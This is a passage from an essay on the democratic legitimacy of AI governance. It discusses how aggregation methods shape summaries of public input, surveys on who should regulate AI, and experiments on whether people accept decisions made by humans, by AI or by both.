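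By a simple count, the firm rule has 620 supporters, a clear majority. Some systems instead rank statements by how well they appeal to people who usually disagree. Polis, the software Anthropic used for its 2023 exercise, does this roughly by multiplying each group's level of support. The firm rule then scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the vague one scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Readers of a summary based on the simple count would learn that most people want a 1% limit, while readers of one based on the Polis scores would learn only that people want companies to be careful.

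Neither summary is wrong. The first counts how many people hold each view, while the second identifies views they share, which helps in writing a constitution that most people can accept. Anthropic's public constitution similarly left out divisive statements, such as those on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. But people disagree about risk thresholds, so a system that looks for agreement will tend to leave them out.

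Revel and Pénigaud therefore argue that these summaries must not bind anyone. In their view, the collective will does not exist apart from some procedure for finding it, and different reasonable procedures give different results. They think a summary should work like a compass, which helps people find a direction without prescribing the route. They worry that officials will mistake the output for the people's decision, or use it to justify what they had already decided.

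Different voting systems can also produce different winners from the same ballots, and critics could reply that we still treat election results as binding. But voters know the system in advance, anyone can recount the ballots, and the losers can try again in a few years. Hardly anyone can check how a language model reduced a million comments to a page. The simplest solution is to put that page to a vote in a legislature or a referendum, so that the summary helps people decide but only the vote is binding.

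### What polls say about who should decide

In the questionnaire for the Swiss assembly, 31% of respondents said the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 17% chose independent oversight bodies, 8% the EU and 6% technology companies, while 27% didn't know. 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, but only 10% had high trust in technology companies. The questionnaire came from a university, which may have slightly raised the figure for universities.

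The low response rate is a bigger problem. In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly, but nine out of ten people who received the letter didn't answer. If those people were evenly split, the true figure would be 52%.

In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and about seven in ten thought independent experts should test AI systems. In a Pew survey of more than 5,000 American adults that year, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

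None of these surveys asked who should be able to approve or block the release of a particular model. They are good evidence that people don't want companies to decide alone, but only weak evidence of who they want to decide instead. Someone who wants independent experts to test a model may still want elected politicians to decide what to do with the results.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

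The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the classic study of acceptance. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, whether or not they got the result they wanted. They cared whether officials listened, seemed unbiased and treated them with respect. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported obeying the law more.

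This suggests that a frontier developer could find a ban easier to accept after a fair hearing. But Tyler relied on people's own accounts, and someone who already respects the courts may be more likely to remember a hearing as fair. Chicago residents with a traffic ticket also had much less at stake than a company with a billion-dollar model.

Later experiments suggest that outcomes matter more than one might expect from Tyler's work. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues report many experiments that varied both how a decision was made and who benefited. Fair procedures increased acceptance, but whether people liked the outcome had a much larger effect. A regulator that blocks a popular model should therefore expect anger even if its process is excellent.

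### Human, AI and mixed decision-makers

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) randomly assigned 572 people in Germany to read about EU policy made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the quality of the process and its results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but they tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

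This is encouraging for AI-assisted assessment with people in charge, but the experiment could have missed a small difference. With roughly 190 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The participants also read only a short description and had nothing at stake. They might react differently if a mixed panel approved a model that then shut down their local hospital.

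Part of the objection to AI seems to be about accuracy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, mainly because they doubted that the AI would reach the right result and consider the case thoroughly. Giving people a hearing before the AI, and making its decisions easier to interpret, reduced the gap.

Information about accuracy can change people's views directly. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people in Britain to compare AI systems for handling visa and parking permit applications, randomly varying features such as accuracy, cost and the amount of human involvement. People were more willing to accept systems that were accurate or had an appeals process. More human involvement usually increased acceptance too, but it did little to make up for poor accuracy.

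People may lose trust in a system once they see it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An AI assessor with an excellent record could therefore lose public support after one widely reported mistake, while a less accurate human panel kept its support.

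Some people also resist the use of AI in public consultation itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described the same discussion tasks to 1,850 Germans, with either AI or people running them. When AI was in charge, respondents were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. A consultation that used AI to reach more people could therefore discourage some of them from taking part.

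None of these experiments was about releasing a frontier model, and no published experiment seems to be. The closest are about permits and court rulings, where a mistake mostly harms one person and can be corrected on appeal. A useful experiment would describe the same release to several thousand people and vary who approved it, how accurate the approver's past decisions had been, whether outsiders could appeal, and whether the model later did harm. Until someone runs such an experiment, claims about what the public would accept are mostly guesses.

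### Winning acceptance without giving up control

Even good evidence of acceptance wouldn't show that people had any influence. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave 179 students a task and set a goal for how much work they should complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it was fairer than those who had no say did.

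A little control can have a similar effect. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how much they could adjust them mattered little. An agency could take advantage of this by letting the public choose between two nearly identical safety rules.

A company can reasonably listen to people after making a decision, and treating them with respect is valuable in itself. But it is wrong to use the resulting goodwill as evidence that the public authorised the decision. For example, a company might hold a six-week consultation, thank everyone for their comments, publish the code it had always planned and report that 80% of participants were satisfied. Those participants would be giving the company descriptive legitimacy without having gained any power over it.

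Procedures meant to increase public acceptance don't always do so. Martin and Waldman (2023), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found that notices and impact assessments generally didn't make companies' automated decisions seem more legitimate, whereas a right of appeal helped when the outcome was bad. In an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) found that, compared with not holding a mini-public, holding one increased political support if the government adopted its recommendations but reduced support if the government rejected them.

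This gives officials a practical reason to be honest, but only when the public can find out what happened to its advice. Before a consultation begins, the agency should say which choices are still open and who will make them. Afterwards, it should publish each of the public's main recommendations with its decision and reasons. If it can't name anything that a different public response would have changed, it shouldn't describe the exercise as giving the public a say.
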